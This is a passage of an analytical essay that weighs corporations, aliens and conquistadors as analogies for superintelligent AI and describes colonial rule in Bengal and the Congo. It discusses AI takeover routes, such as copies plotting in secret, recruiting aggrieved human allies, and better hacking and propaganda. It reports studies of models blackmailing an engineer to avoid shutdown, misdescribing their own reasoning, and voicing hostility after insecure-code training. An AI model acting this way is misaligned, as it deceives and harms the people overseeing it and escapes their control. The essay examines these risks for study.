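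The idea has spread widely. Boing Boing (2017) reported Stross's talk under the slogan that companies are slow AIs, and its writer said he shared the view. The columnist John Naughton has applied the idea to Facebook. In *Corporations as Paperclip Maximizers*, Mishra (2025) called Stross's comparison "at once simple and profound".

People who accept the comparison draw opposite conclusions from it. In Edge's *I, For One, Welcome Our Superintelligent Machine Overlords*, the physicist Garrett Lisi calls corporations sociopaths that have done great damage, but he still thinks they have been a great force for good because they compete to supply products and mostly obey the law. Boards of directors already delegate much of their power, he says, and will delegate more of it to computers until machines run the companies and, through them, the world. He expects life to go on much as now, with cheaper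 goods and more leisure. In an abstract quoted in io9's *Collectively intelligent artificial creatures are already among us, argues scientist*, the computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers calls the risk of a robot takeover very small and adds that people already share the world with artificial creatures, namely corporations.

The short-story writer Ted Chiang (2017), in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, finds the same resemblance alarming. He starts from Elon Musk's example of a strawberry-picking AI that ends up covering the Earth in strawberry fields. Chiang used to find it odd that a machine clever enough to do this would never consider whether it was a good idea. Then he decided that companies already behave this way. Their managers can ask whether a plan is a good idea, but the market doesn't reward them for it. For example, when Uber wanted more drivers with new cars,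 it persuaded people with bad credit to take out car loans and deducted the payments from their earnings.

Lisi and Chiang mostly agree about what companies are like, but they judge them by different measures. Lisi counts products, prices and leisure, so he mostly measures income. Chiang is more concerned with power, and complains that it is almost impossible to run a business online without Google's services. Quiet Babylon's *The Singularity Already Happened; We Got Corporations* grants that profit-seeking firms have generally added a lot of value to the world, then turns to important cases that this generalization leaves out. A person can accept both points and still not know how to weigh them against each other.

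We can't learn much about AI from either conclusion until someone shows that an AI would resemble a company in the relevant way. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander made this objection to Chiang in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (Slate Star Codex, 2018). Fusion power plants would resemble stars, he wrote, but nobody concludes that stars are the real fusion plants and that engineers will never build any others. Some of his readers protested that Chiang was attacking capitalism and using AI only as an illustration. They have a point, since most of the essay is about technology companies. But Chiang also writes that fears of AI needn't reflect a real threat, and that they reflect billionaires' inability to see moderation as a virtue. Alexander answers that the worry began with the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, not with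 billionaires, and that the technology industry took an interest later.

Alexander does accept that the resemblance is real. He says everyone at Facebook knows that people enjoy seeing their friends in person, but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge. He expects that a superintelligence would likewise understand what humans value without caring about it.

### What a company does better than a person

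In Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, Yudkowsky went through the abilities that would make an AI dangerous and asked which of them companies have, rather than whether companies are superintelligent.

Companies are far better than any individual at work that people can divide up. Boeing can design a much better airliner than any of its engineers could alone, because one team can work on the wings while another works on the engines. Companies have less of an advantage at tasks that are hard to divide. Yudkowsky imagines Microsoft trying to win at the board game Go in 2010. It could let its strongest employee play, and a committee of good players wouldn't do much better, so the company would lose to the world champion. Similarly, in 1999 Garry Kasparov played one game of chess against the rest of the world. Over 50,000 people voted on the replies to his moves. For most of the game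 they followed the advice of one strong fifteen-year-old, Irina Krush, and Kasparov won.

A company can also collect ideas from many people and use the best one, but the gains shrink quickly as it adds people. Suppose one person's ideas score 100 on average, with a standard deviation of 20. If each person offers one idea, the best will score about 131 on average with ten people, 150 with a hundred and 165 with a thousand. Even this assumes that people think independently and that the boss can tell which idea is best. In 2016 the program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that a professional commentator took for a mistake, and it went on to win the game. If a junior employee had suggested that move to a company of Go players, the managers would probably have turned it down.

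So it matters whether running a country is more like designing an airliner or playing Go. Yudkowsky thinks corporate strategy is more like Go, and that companies are usually worse strategists than their smartest employee. He offers no measurements, and some government work, such as running a tax office, clearly can be divided well among many people. But companies have the smallest advantage over a talented person in planning and persuasion, which an AI would need in order to rule.

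Companies don't think faster than individual people. A large company gets through a huge amount of work in a week, but each decision waits for somebody to read, think and reply. Adding employees doesn't shorten a train of thought that takes one person an hour. An AI might both get through more work and react sooner than any human could.

Corporations are also poor at improving their own intelligence. A company can reorganise its departments, but it can't redesign the brains of its staff, and Arbital notes that attempts to make the whole company think better tend to produce more bureaucracy. Very few companies run internal prediction markets, in which employees bet on whether a project will finish on time. Yudkowsky suspects this is because the results embarrass overconfident managers. An AI, by contrast, might be able to start the intelligence explosion that Good described, and to make perfectly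 cooperative copies of itself whenever it gets more computers.

Finally, the people in a company don't all want the same thing. An executive may pass up a profit because he fears a lawsuit or would rather go home. Yudkowsky admits that some companies have behaved like psychopaths towards outsiders, citing tobacco companies, but even tobacco executives would object to a plan that turned them into paperclips. Unlike a paperclip maximizer, a company has people inside it who can object, so it very seldom acts against the personal interests of all its directors, employees and shareholders at once.

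Bostrom's categories support much the same conclusion. He distinguishes speed superintelligence, which thinks as people do but much faster, from quality superintelligence, which has better thoughts, and collective superintelligence, which consists of many lesser minds organised very well. AISafety.info places companies closest to the collective kind, because they can design every part of a smartphone or sell coffee in thousands of places at once. But no number of employees could write an operating system in a minute. AISafety.info also suggests that ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to invent general relativity. That claim is untested, and one reader replied that a sufficiently clever organisation might manage it. Bostrom reserves the term "collective superintelligence" for groups that far outperform every existing organisation, so no present company could qualify.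 Companies are therefore evidence about moderately superhuman groups, and applying that evidence to collective superintelligence requires extrapolation.

### What holds companies back

Arbital lists the groups a company has to deal with: other companies of equal size, alliances of larger ones, governments, an opinionated public and trading partners. All of them are made up of people who think as fast as the company's own staff, so no company can plan far enough ahead of them to ignore them.

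The law can also punish the individuals who run a company. Suppose a chief executive could double the company's profits by having a rival murdered. Most of the gain would go to the shareholders, while the executive and whoever helped him would risk prison. Their share of the reward would be too small to justify that risk, even if the plan would benefit the company.

These restraints sometimes fail. Managers can spend money on changing the rules they have to follow. Stross illustrates how this may happen with Ernest Marples, a British transport minister who oversaw the closure of many branch railway lines in the 1960s while the government built roads, and who made a fortune from shares in motorway builders. Chiang complained in 2017 that Google, Facebook and Amazon had escaped American competition law because they dominated their markets without raising prices for consumers. The US government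 did eventually sue Google over its search business, in October 2020. A judge ruled in August 2024 that the company had kept an illegal monopoly, and he ordered remedies in September 2025. The case took five years, but Google's managers also needed years to build anything new, so the court was still dealing with roughly the same company at the end. If a company could remake itself every week, a judgment that took five years would be about a company that no longer existed.

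A company's employees protect some outsiders better than others. They will usually refuse to do anything that would kill their own families, but they are less likely to resign over a product that slowly harms strangers, as the history of tobacco shows. Their refusal makes the worst outcomes unlikely, but it gives ordinary people little protection against being overcharged, exposed to small amounts of poison or induced to spend too much time on screens.

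### The catastrophe that companies should have caused

The AI researcher Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, used companies to test the usual argument that superhuman AI will destroy humanity. She replaced "AI" with "corporation" in the argument and left nearly everything else unchanged. In brief, the new version is as follows.

1. Any given corporation is likely to be goal-directed, because pursuing goals pays.
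2. Its goals will probably be about as bad for humans as an empty universe. Nobody knows how to state human values precisely or how to make a corporation adopt them. It is easy, though, to find a goal such as "maximize company revenue", which is useful for a while and terrible if someone pursues it without limit.
3. Corporations with bad goals will take control of the future. They may do it quickly, by means of superior technology and planning, or slowly, by accumulating money and power, since a corporation has far more intelligence than a person.

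It follows that the future will very likely be bad. But companies have existed for centuries, and most people think they cause serious problems but won't end humanity. Grace concludes that the argument proves too much. A few parts of it, such as the remarks about how machine learning produces goals, don't apply to companies, but she doesn't think the argument depends on those parts.

She expects people to answer that companies are made of humans, or aren't smart enough, or don't pursue their goals consistently enough. She accepts that any of these might explain the difference, but says the original argument should then include it as a premise, so that the argument applies to AI and not to companies. That seems right. Her substitution shows that different goals plus superhuman ability aren't enough to produce a catastrophe, and that anyone who predicts one has to say what else is needed. It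 doesn't show that AI is safe, and she considers the risk to humanity a reasonable concern.

The third step is the weakest part of the corporate version of the argument. A company is much more capable than any one of its customers, but it has to contend with other companies, and with governments that are more powerful than all of them. Defenders of the original argument reply that AI systems, unlike companies, might keep getting more capable until they outmatched everyone else put together. They argue that a company is limited because it draws on a small fraction of humanity, its staff only partly share its aims, and coordinating them gets harder as it grows.

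The second step also looks weaker after the substitution. Grace points out that companies' goals differ from human goals but overlap with them enough that many people are broadly glad companies exist. A bakery whose owner cares only about money still has to bake bread that people want to eat. One of her critics replied that this overlap may not last as ability increases. A bakery that pursues revenue a bit harder makes better bread, but one that pursues it with superhuman skill might create advertising that nobody can resist. Grace herself describes a mild version of this, in which AI systems work to increase Amazon's market share within the law. Everyone buys huge amounts of stuff and wonders whether it is too much, but nobody gets killed. For ordinary people, this would be a rather better outcome than the one in the standard argument, though not a great one.

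### Governments are the harder case

Another critic said that Grace had picked the wrong organisations. The governments of the United States and China are larger and more powerful than any company, and if great power is what makes an agent dangerous, the analogy should use the most powerful human organisations. Governments have built thousands of nuclear weapons and have apparently come close to using them several times. Some have brought disaster on their own people. Between 1959 and 1961, for example, the Chinese government's policies caused a famine that killed tens of millions.

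The critic added that companies may owe part of their good record to governments. No government would let a company keep nuclear weapons, and if companies were the strongest organisations on Earth, some might want them. Lisi, in his essay for Edge, also fears governments more than companies. Governments write their own laws, he says, and even the best have tortured people when they thought their survival was at stake. He expects the first superintelligent machines to belong to governments, which undermines much of his optimistic forecast.

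This reply is strong here, because machine rule is a form of government. Citizens can't leave a bad government as easily as customers can leave a bad bank. But some governments are rich democracies, where ordinary people live longer and more freely than almost anyone before them. The critic admitted that it isn't clear whether the record of governments supports or undermines the argument for AI risk. No government has ever ruled everybody, and none has lasted forever. The critic thought it plausible, though not probable, that new technology would change both.

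The historical record of governments or companies can't include human extinction, because nobody would be left to write it down. This weakens Grace's observation that the disaster hasn't happened, but only partly, since dangerous organisations should also have caused many disasters short of extinction. Governments have caused a good number of those, and companies fewer.

### Whether machines could escape the restraints

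If rivals keep companies tolerable, the important question is whether AI systems would have rivals too. Some people think they would, and one of them compared AI systems to soldiers. A soldier today can kill far more people than a soldier with a sword, but no single soldier can take over a country, because the other soldiers have better weapons too. To seize power, he has to persuade much of the army to join him. Plotters find it hard to trust one another, since each has already shown that he breaks promises, and many coups fail.

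AI systems might find plotting easier than officers do, because thousands of copies of one system would have the same goals and ways of thinking, which no group of officers does. They would still have to keep the plot secret from humans and from other systems. It is hard to say whether developers should want AI systems to be good at cooperating, since that skill would make them better at both working with others and plotting.

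Yudkowsky thinks a single system might not need allies. In his example, the leading AI project is two months ahead of the next. If its system starts to improve itself and thinks thousands of times faster than people, those two months become an enormous lead, and the system could stop bargaining with others. Grace replies that feedback loops can run at very different speeds, and that technology has long helped people make better technology without any sudden explosion. She also doubts that intelligence beats every other advantage. People with an IQ of 130 apparently earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average, and Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, isn't a major force in the world.

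The point about Mensa proves less than the one about feedback loops. Clever people live among other clever people who think at about the same speed, and Yudkowsky expects that situation to end. But his forecast depends on how fast a system can improve itself and how far it gets before others catch up. We can't learn either from companies, because they have never been able to improve themselves in this way.

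### Companies that machines run

People can check Lisi's prediction that boards will hand their decisions to computers more directly than any other part of the comparison. The available cases are small, and they differ in how much decision-making the humans gave up.

In the spring of 2025 Anthropic let its model Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. Claude chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, who were mostly Anthropic employees. They talked it into discounts, and it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. It also told people it would deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. In December Anthropic reported that newer models with stricter procedures were mostly running the shop at a profit, so the spring losses are weak evidence of what later systems can do. The trial tested whether a model could manage a business.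 It didn't test whether anyone could control a business that a model managed, because Anthropic owned the shop and could close it at any time.

Landlords have delegated decisions that matter more to ordinary people, such as how much rent to charge. In 2024 the US Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents. The department alleged that competing landlords fed private data into the software, which then helped them raise rents together, and that it could accept its own recommendations automatically. RealPage denied wrongdoing and agreed in November 2025 to a proposed settlement that limits the data it may use. If the allegations are right, companies with separate names and owners can stop competing because they all take advice from the same software, even when that software is far from superintelligent.

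The law still requires humans at the top of a corporation. In Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, every director must be a natural person. Courts have also refused to let companies blame their software. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about refunds, rejecting the airline's argument that, in effect, the chatbot was responsible for its own words. But a human director can still approve whatever a machine proposes, and as the example of Bess's council showed, a formal right to refuse may offer little protection.

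The table takes each restraint in turn and asks what becomes of it if the delegation goes much further.

| Restraint on a company that people run | If AI makes nearly all the decisions |
|---|---|
| Rivals of similar ability | It remains if the AI-run companies stay about equal and don't act together |
| Courts and regulators that can keep up | It weakens as decisions come faster and become harder to understand |
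| Managers' fear of prison or disgrace | It works only on the humans who still sign things |
| Employees who refuse, leak or drag their feet | It disappears along with the employees |
| The need to sell people something they want | It remains while people have money and the company needs it |

Lisi's optimism depends mostly on the last row. He argues that the first superhuman machines will be so expensive to run that they will have to earn money, and will therefore be motivated, "at least for a while", to cater to humans and serve customers even better than humans do. This is the right kind of argument because it names a cause, the machines' running costs. But machines that became cheap to run, or already owned what they needed, would have less reason to look after customers.

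A limited form of the hopeful conclusion passes the test for analogies. Ordinary people can live alongside companies that are cleverer than they are in some ways and indifferent to them, and can do well out of it. The same could be true of AI-run companies that compete with one another under governments that humans control. It would be much less likely if one AI system ran most of the companies, or if the government had also handed its decisions over to AI.

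Chiang's complaint applies more easily to AI. Companies do harm when somebody sets a target, such as revenue or time spent on a website, and people suffer in ways that the target doesn't measure. This can happen whether the managers are humans or machines. Human managers sometimes feel ashamed of it, and a few resign or talk to journalists. An AI manager might have no such scruples. If its developers had managed to give it some, though, it might be more reliable than a human whose bonus depends on the target.

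The analogy doesn't support the claim that superintelligences would be no more dangerous than companies, or the opposite claim that companies are the real danger and AI a distraction. Both assume that any superhuman agent would be restrained as companies are, but those restraints come largely from a company's surroundings and the people inside it. Most companies also don't rule anyone. Their customers can sue them, boycott them or complain to a more powerful government, which people ruled by a company with its own soldiers and tax collectors usually could not do.

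## Aliens and conquerors as a model

A company is tolerable mostly because of the people who work for it, buy from it and can take it to court. People who compare superintelligence to aliens imagine a ruler with none of those ties, one that comes from outside with better technology, unknown motives and no history in common with us.

### A message from space

The best-known version of the alien analogy is by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, according to Time's summary, a superior alien civilisation emails humanity to say that it will arrive in 30 to 50 years. Humanity sends an automatic reply that it is out of the office and will answer when it gets back. Russell showed the email, addressed to the United Nations, to a conference of AI researchers in 2020, according to ZDNet's *Stuart Russell*.

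The joke's point is that a species with decades of warning should use them to prepare, even if the aliens might not be dangerous. But nothing in the email indicates how people would live once the aliens had landed. Russell comes a little closer to that in NDTV's *Can AI Destroy Humanity?*, where he asks how people could keep power forever over entities more powerful than themselves, and finds it very hard to think of an answer. But people can lose power without living badly, like the retired Boeing man in Bess's story, who had no power at all and was delighted.

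The historian Yuval Noah Harari has been more worried about culture. In 2023 he predicted that AI would soon take in everything people had made since the Stone Age and start producing a new culture "coming from an alien intelligence" (Fortune, 2023). In a January 2026 speech at Davos, which appears in Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026), he called AI systems immigrants who would come in their millions, at the speed of light and without visas. He said they would bring benefits, such as AI doctors and teachers. But opponents of immigration complain that immigrants take jobs, change the culture and may be disloyal. Harari wasn't sure that this is true of all human immigrants, but he said it would definitely be true of AI immigrants.

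He expects AI immigrants to be loyal to a company or government overseas, most probably in the United States or China. If he is right, people in Kenya or Peru would be ruled by the foreigners who owned the machines, so their situation would be more like living under an ordinary empire than under aliens.

At the same session Harari told the story of Vortigern, a fifth-century king in Britain who was short of soldiers and hired Anglo-Saxon mercenaries to fight the Picts and Scots. The mercenaries did so, liked the country and took it over. This story fits AI better than Russell's email story does, because nobody invited the aliens, while companies and governments bring in AI systems to do useful work. The history is shaky, though. The earliest account is by Gildas, a monk who wrote roughly a century later and wanted to show that the Britons had deserved their misfortunes.

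Nobody has ever met an alien, so the alien comparison has no facts of its own to check. People who find it frightening draw instead on encounters between human societies, as Harari did with his fifth-century example. The physicist Stephen Hawking did this openly in 2010, when he said that a visit from aliens might go for us as Columbus's landing in America went for Native Americans. The comparison really rests on conquest, which historians know a lot about.

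### Three small armies

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) argues that an AI could take over the world without becoming stronger than everybody else combined, though many people assume otherwise. He supports this with three conquests by very small forces.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, to conquer an empire of several million people. He took the emperor, Moctezuma, hostage and ruled through him. When a Spanish force twice the size of his own came to arrest him, he beat it and recruited the survivors. In the summer of 1520 the people of the capital, Tenochtitlan, drove him out with heavy losses. He came back the next May with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies, and won.

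Francisco Pizarro had 168 soldiers when he reached the Inca empire in 1532. The empire was larger than the Aztec one, but a plague and a civil war had badly weakened it. Pizarro promised the emperor peace, ambushed him, gave orders through him for some months and then murdered him. The Spanish went on to govern through puppets. One of them, Manco Inca, escaped and wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements, but he couldn't retake the capital.

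Afonso de Albuquerque usually commanded about a thousand Portuguese soldiers. He set out to seize the main ports of the Indian Ocean, which then carried most of the world's trade. The states that held those ports had gunpowder and sometimes more cannons than he did.

Kokotajlo infers that a small force can occasionally conquer large parts of the world even if it starts with a tiny share of the resources, knows little about the place and spends much of its time fighting itself. Its technology and strategy must be better than its opponents', but only slightly. He doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's weapons and training would have taken Mexico. He says the Spanish and Portuguese had practised in the Canary Islands and along the African coast, and their opponents had never dealt with anything similar.

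Kokotajlo argues that an AI takeover wouldn't require fantastic inventions. The machines would need only better drone software, hacking and propaganda than their rivals. He also suggests that the war might be between people with AI advisers and people without them, and that the advisers might end up ruling the winners. Russell, by contrast, told NDTV that machines with a better grasp of physics might be able to turn off the sun for a few days.

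He wrote as an amateur, relying mainly on encyclopedia articles, though he says he has since read several histories and stands by his claims. At least one of those claims overstates Afonso's success. He says Afonso completed the plan by 1513, but Afonso's attack on Aden failed that year, and without Aden the Portuguese couldn't reliably close the Red Sea to other traders.

Kokotajlo also denies that he picked only the successes. He thinks the conquistadors had few failures, but they had some serious ones. Pánfilo de Narváez, the commander who had come to arrest Cortés, landed in Florida in 1528 with about 400 men, and only four of those who marched inland got back to Mexico. The Mapuche in southern Chile held off the Spanish for more than two centuries. These failures don't affect his conclusion, which is only that such conquests are possible, but they matter for estimating how often a small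 force succeeds.

### Disease and local allies

Matthew Barnett, who later objected to the chimpanzee comparison, thought that Kokotajlo had underrated the role of disease. Europeans brought smallpox, measles and other infections to which people in the Americas had no immunity. On this view, an empire that lost 90% of its people also lost its chain of command, and little of its civilisation remained to be conquered.

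Kokotajlo answered that Afonso had won without help from disease. He added that even an empire reduced to a tenth of its size would have been vastly bigger than the army that beat it. For a while he limited his claim to times of chaos and disruption, but he dropped that limit after reading more.

The dates in Mexico partly support Barnett. Cortés took Moctezuma hostage before smallpox arrived, but then he lost Tenochtitlan. The epidemic reached the city in the autumn of 1520 and killed the new emperor and much of the population, and Cortés won the following summer. But the 90% figure covers a century of epidemics. The first one probably killed less than half the population, and it killed many of Cortés's allies too.

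Those allies may matter more than the disease. By Kokotajlo's own figures, the final assault included between 80 and 200 local warriors for every Spaniard. One of the myths in the historian Matthew Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003) is that a handful of Spaniards conquered the empire alone. Most of the army that defeated the Aztecs came from neighbouring peoples who had paid them tribute or fought them for years. Kokotajlo accepts that the allies were crucial, and treats the ability to recruit them as part of the conquistadors' skill. An AI that tried the same thing would need many people with a grievance against whoever was in charge, and such people wouldn't be hard to find.

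### How the conquered fared

All of this concerns how a conqueror wins. Ordinary people also need to know what happens afterwards, and the speed of a conquest doesn't determine whether it leaves them fairly well off or ruined.

The Mexica lost nearly everything they had as a people. The Spanish built Mexico City on the ruins of Tenochtitlan, suppressed the old religion, and gave individual conquerors the right to collect tribute and labour from whole towns. The people of Tlaxcala, who were old enemies of the Mexica and had sided with Cortés, did better. *Some random thoughts about historical colonization conflicts*, an essay by an amateur who came to the subject through a novel, lists exemptions from tribute, somewhat better jobs, and the right to bear arms and keep their own names. Historians have also documented that Tlaxcala had its own native council and that the Crown promised never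 to hand it over to a private lord.

Most of these benefits went to nobles, though. Tlaxcalan commoners still had to grow maize for the king's tribute and were drafted to build the Spanish city of Puebla. Epidemics killed most of them over the century, as happened elsewhere. Moctezuma's daughter Isabel, though on the losing side, received the tribute and labour of the town of Tacuba. Ordinary Tlaxcalans lived better than ordinary Mexica in some ways, but far worse than Isabel did.

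The same essay compares the Māori of New Zealand with Aboriginal Australians. Both peoples lost most of their land and much of their population under British colonization. But in 1840 many Māori chiefs signed the Treaty of Waitangi, which promised to protect Māori land rights. The English text gave away much more sovereignty than the Māori text did. In Australia, the British treated the land as belonging to nobody.

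The writer offers several explanations. The Māori had bought guns and built good forts, so fighting them was expensive. They also had chiefs who could negotiate and goods the British wanted to buy. And the British settled New Zealand about fifty years later than Australia, after humanitarian campaigners at home had made the treatment of Aboriginal people an embarrassment. So the conquerors' values made some difference, but most of the explanations concern what the weaker side could offer or threaten.

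### Does early cooperation pay?

Some people take the story of Tlaxcala as advice to join a stronger power early and be rewarded, if it is going to win anyway. One reader of the essay called this a fairly robust strategy in hindsight, because the Spanish were legalistic and mostly wanted trade and recognition for their king. The writer replied that the Spanish had wanted gold and forced labour much more than trade. And no one in Mexico could have known how the Spanish treated their allies, especially as Cortés was acting without his superiors' permission.

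What happened to individual peoples doesn't show that those who cooperated soonest did best.

| People | What they did first | What they got |
|---|---|---|
| Mexica | Received Cortés in the capital, then fought him | Capital destroyed, tribute and forced labour |
| Tlaxcala | Fought Cortés, then joined him | Own council, royal protection, tribute in maize |
| Huejotzingo | Joined Cortés without fighting him | Tribute that its council called ruinous |
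| Māori | Traded, signed a treaty, later fought | Some legal recognition, loss of most land |

Tlaxcala fought Cortés for part of September 1519 before it changed sides, so he knew how well its warriors fought. Its neighbour Huejotzingo never fought him, and in 1560 Huejotzingo's council wrote to King Philip II that its people had welcomed the Spanish, helped them in the war, and were now being crushed by tribute.

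A more likely reason for Tlaxcala's better treatment is that the Spanish still needed its help. Tlaxcalans fought for them in Guatemala in the 1520s, and in 1591 about 400 Tlaxcalan families moved north to settle a violent frontier in exchange for privileges including horses and weapons. But Kokotajlo notes that the Spanish broke their treaties with their allies and took control of the whole region.

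An AI might keep its promises for a similar reason. If it faced rival systems, it could need human help to beat them, and a reputation for treating its allies well would attract more of them. It would lose that reason once it had beaten all its rivals. The advice also works less well if everybody follows it. If every people in Mexico had joined Cortés at once, he couldn't have exempted them all from tribute, because somebody had to pay it. Tlaxcala gained partly by ending up in a better position than its neighbours, and humanity as a whole can't gain that way.

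### How a machine differs from a conqueror

Some differences suggest that people would do better under machines than the Mexica did under Spain. Cortés arrived in Mexico unable to speak to anyone he met. AI systems, as Barnett pointed out, learn from human writing and are selected by humans, so they know our languages, laws and moral arguments before they have any power. Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* argues that natural selection tends to make creatures selfish and aggressive, because most organisms destroy their rivals when they can get away with it. AI systems didn't evolve that way, so we may be projecting our own nature onto them when we expect them to subjugate us.

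Aggression is not the main cause of conquest, so its absence in a machine is only limited reassurance. Cortés used violence to get gold and power. A machine without aggression could likewise remove people who stood in the way of its goals.

Russell now draws a much darker conclusion from the training on human writing. Until about 2020, he says in Hindustan Times' *AI that learns from humans is picking up our survival instinct*, researchers tried to build machines that chose actions likely to serve their own interests. Since then they have trained machines to imitate people, in effect producing "imitation humans". The people who wrote the training data wanted to be rich, stay alive, win votes and gain power, so he expects the machines to want the same things. This fits poorly with his email from space, in which the danger came from strangers. If his newer view is right, the conquistadors are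 a better comparison than aliens because the machines would share their motives.

Other differences suggest a worse outcome. The conquerors, however cruel, had human needs. They wanted people to work their mines and fields, so every death left them with fewer workers. They also wanted converts. In 1537 Pope Paul III declared that the peoples of the Americas were truly human and must not be enslaved, and friars who campaigned against the settlers' abuses could appeal to a king who shared their religion. Many conquerors had children with local women, so some of the next generation had family on both sides. A superintelligence might need no workers, seek no converts and have no children with humans.

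Australia gives some idea of what happens when these needs are weaker. British settlers there mostly wanted land for sheep, and had less use for the people living on it than the Spanish had for the people of Mexico.

The biophysicist Gregory Stock, in *'We're the best servants anyone could dream of!'*, expects AI to keep humans around because they are so useful to it. But he also finds it plausible that within 200 years people will seem like ants to such machines, which could then dispose of them easily, even by accident. If he is right about both, people will be safe only as long as they stay useful.

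### How alien is a trained system?

The word "alien" can also affect how people treat AI. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who later joined Anthropic, discussed this in his 2024 essay series *Otherness and Control in the Age of AGI*. One of his examples is Timothy Treadwell, who loved grizzly bears and spent thirteen summers living among them in Alaska, until one killed him and his companion in 2003. Carlsmith sees something admirable in Treadwell's gentleness, but not in his belief that the bears felt a kinship with him. He wants people to treat AI systems as possible minds that may deserve kindness, without assuming that kindness will make them safe.

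The economist Robin Hanson suspects that fear of AI is partly prejudice against descendants who will be unlike us. Carlsmith answers, roughly, that people can object to what a machine might do, such as killing them, without objecting to its being different.

How different the machines are from people is a factual question, and researchers disagree about it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), argue that training gives a system strange drives even when it talks like a person, much as an actor can learn to imitate every drunk in a bar without getting drunk. Some evidence from inside the models fits this. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), traced how a version of Claude added 36 and 59. It estimated the total along one path and worked out the last digit along another. When the researchers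 asked how it had done the sum, it instead described the school method of carrying the one.

That concerns arithmetic, and a machine could add in an odd way and still care about people. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues studied models' values by making them choose between many pairs of outcomes. The more capable models had fairly consistent preferences, but few people would defend some of them, such as valuing lives in one country far above lives in another. Ariba Khan and colleagues found in the same year that small changes in how researchers ask this kind of question can change the answers a lot, so the odd preferences may come partly from the test.

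In another experiment, Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write computer code with hidden security holes. It then began to give hostile answers to questions unrelated to code, and sometimes said that AIs should enslave humans. On a set of selected questions, about a fifth of its answers were hostile. It imitated a familiar type of human villain, which supports Russell. But a person who learned to write insecure code wouldn't normally come to favour enslaving humanity, so a trained model's character seems easier to change than a person's.

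Russell's evidence is a set of tests in which AI systems learned that an engineer was going to switch them off, found something compromising in his email and blackmailed him. Anthropic reported such results in 2025 for models from several companies. The researchers had invented the situation and given the models few other options. A character in a thriller would also resort to blackmail at that point, so the tests don't show whether a system wanted to survive or was continuing a familiar story, though the blackmail would harm its victim equally in either case.

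In a 2025 essay, Carlsmith argued that an AI system doesn't need human-like motives to be safe, as long as it behaves well in the situations it will actually meet. This standard is hopeful for a system that works in an office, because its developers can test many of those situations beforehand. A system that governed a country would meet many situations that nobody had thought to test, and it wouldn't be safe to give it real power just to see how it behaved.

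## What life was like under companies and colonial governments

Some companies have had their own soldiers and tax collectors. Two of them ruled in Bengal and the Congo, and their subjects' lives are well documented. Economists have also measured the lasting effects of these companies and several colonial governments. People who compare machines smarter than humans to corporations or conquerors make assumptions about this history, usually without saying which part of it they mean.

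### The East India Company in Bengal

London merchants founded the East India Company in 1600 to trade in Asia. By the 1750s it had an army, which defeated the nawab (ruler) of Bengal at Plassey in 1757. In 1765 the Mughal emperor granted the company the right to collect taxes in Bengal and neighbouring Bihar. The company's shareholders now drew income from one of the richest regions in Asia, while the nawab's officials still ran most of the courts and the police.

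The rains failed in 1769, and so did the rice crop. By the following summer people were eating leaves and selling their children. According to the Victorian historian W. W. Hunter, the company forgave less than 5% of the land tax that year and raised the tax by 10% for the next. Warren Hastings, who became governor in 1772, reported to the directors that net tax receipts had been higher in 1771 than in 1768, before the famine. He admitted that collectors had used violence to keep receipts up. They had also imposed an old levy called *najai*, which made villagers pay the taxes of neighbours who had died or run away.

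Hastings told the directors that at least a third of Bengal's inhabitants had died in the famine. Hunter later turned this into ten million deaths, a figure writers still repeat. But nobody counted Bengal's population until about a century later. The historian Rajat Datta has argued that the famine was severe in some districts and mild in others, especially in the east, and that about 1.2 million people died. Many of the missing had fled. The tax receipts are consistent with either estimate, because the company may have taxed the survivors harshly, or fewer than a third of the taxpayers may have died.

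Even the lower estimate of the death toll is enormous, but it is harder to say how much of it to blame on the company, because drought destroyed the harvest and earlier rulers had also taxed heavily. The company clearly went on collecting taxes while people starved. Adam Smith suggested a reason in 1776. He wrote that the company's officials in India wanted to make a fortune and go home, and that once they had left with their money, they wouldn't care if an earthquake swallowed the country.

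### Rubber in the Congo

King Leopold II of Belgium acquired the Congo as his personal colony in 1885, after persuading other governments that he meant to end the slave trade there. The colony was expensive to hold, and in 1891 and 1892 he declared the land and its raw materials state property and began granting concessions, which gave private companies the sole right to exploit an area. The pneumatic tyre had just made rubber valuable. Abir and Anversoise received concessions for the forests of two river basins in the north, and Leopold held a majority stake in both companies.

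Lowes and Montero's *Concessions, Violence, and Indirect Rule* describes how the companies worked. One or two European agents ran each collecting post and earned more when it produced more. The agents counted the men in the nearby villages and demanded a tax of about 4 kilograms of dried rubber from each man every two weeks. Around Baringa, men spent about ten days out of every fourteen in the forest gathering it. Each post had 25 to 80 riflemen, and another 65 to 100 armed sentries lived in the villages. The companies recruited these men from other parts of the Congo so that they would be willing to shoot. Soldiers had to hand in a human hand for every bullet they used, to prove they hadn't wasted it.

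Sentries whipped, imprisoned or killed men who fell short, and took their relatives hostage. They also imprisoned chiefs whose villages missed the quota, 44 of them around a single post in July 1902. Because the men were in the forest, fields went untended and people starved, which left them more vulnerable to sleeping sickness. Abir's contract was for 30 years and Anversoise's for 50, so both had some reason to make the rubber last. But they had nearly exhausted it by 1905, and left in 1906 amid growing outrage in Europe. Belgium took the colony from Leopold in 1908.

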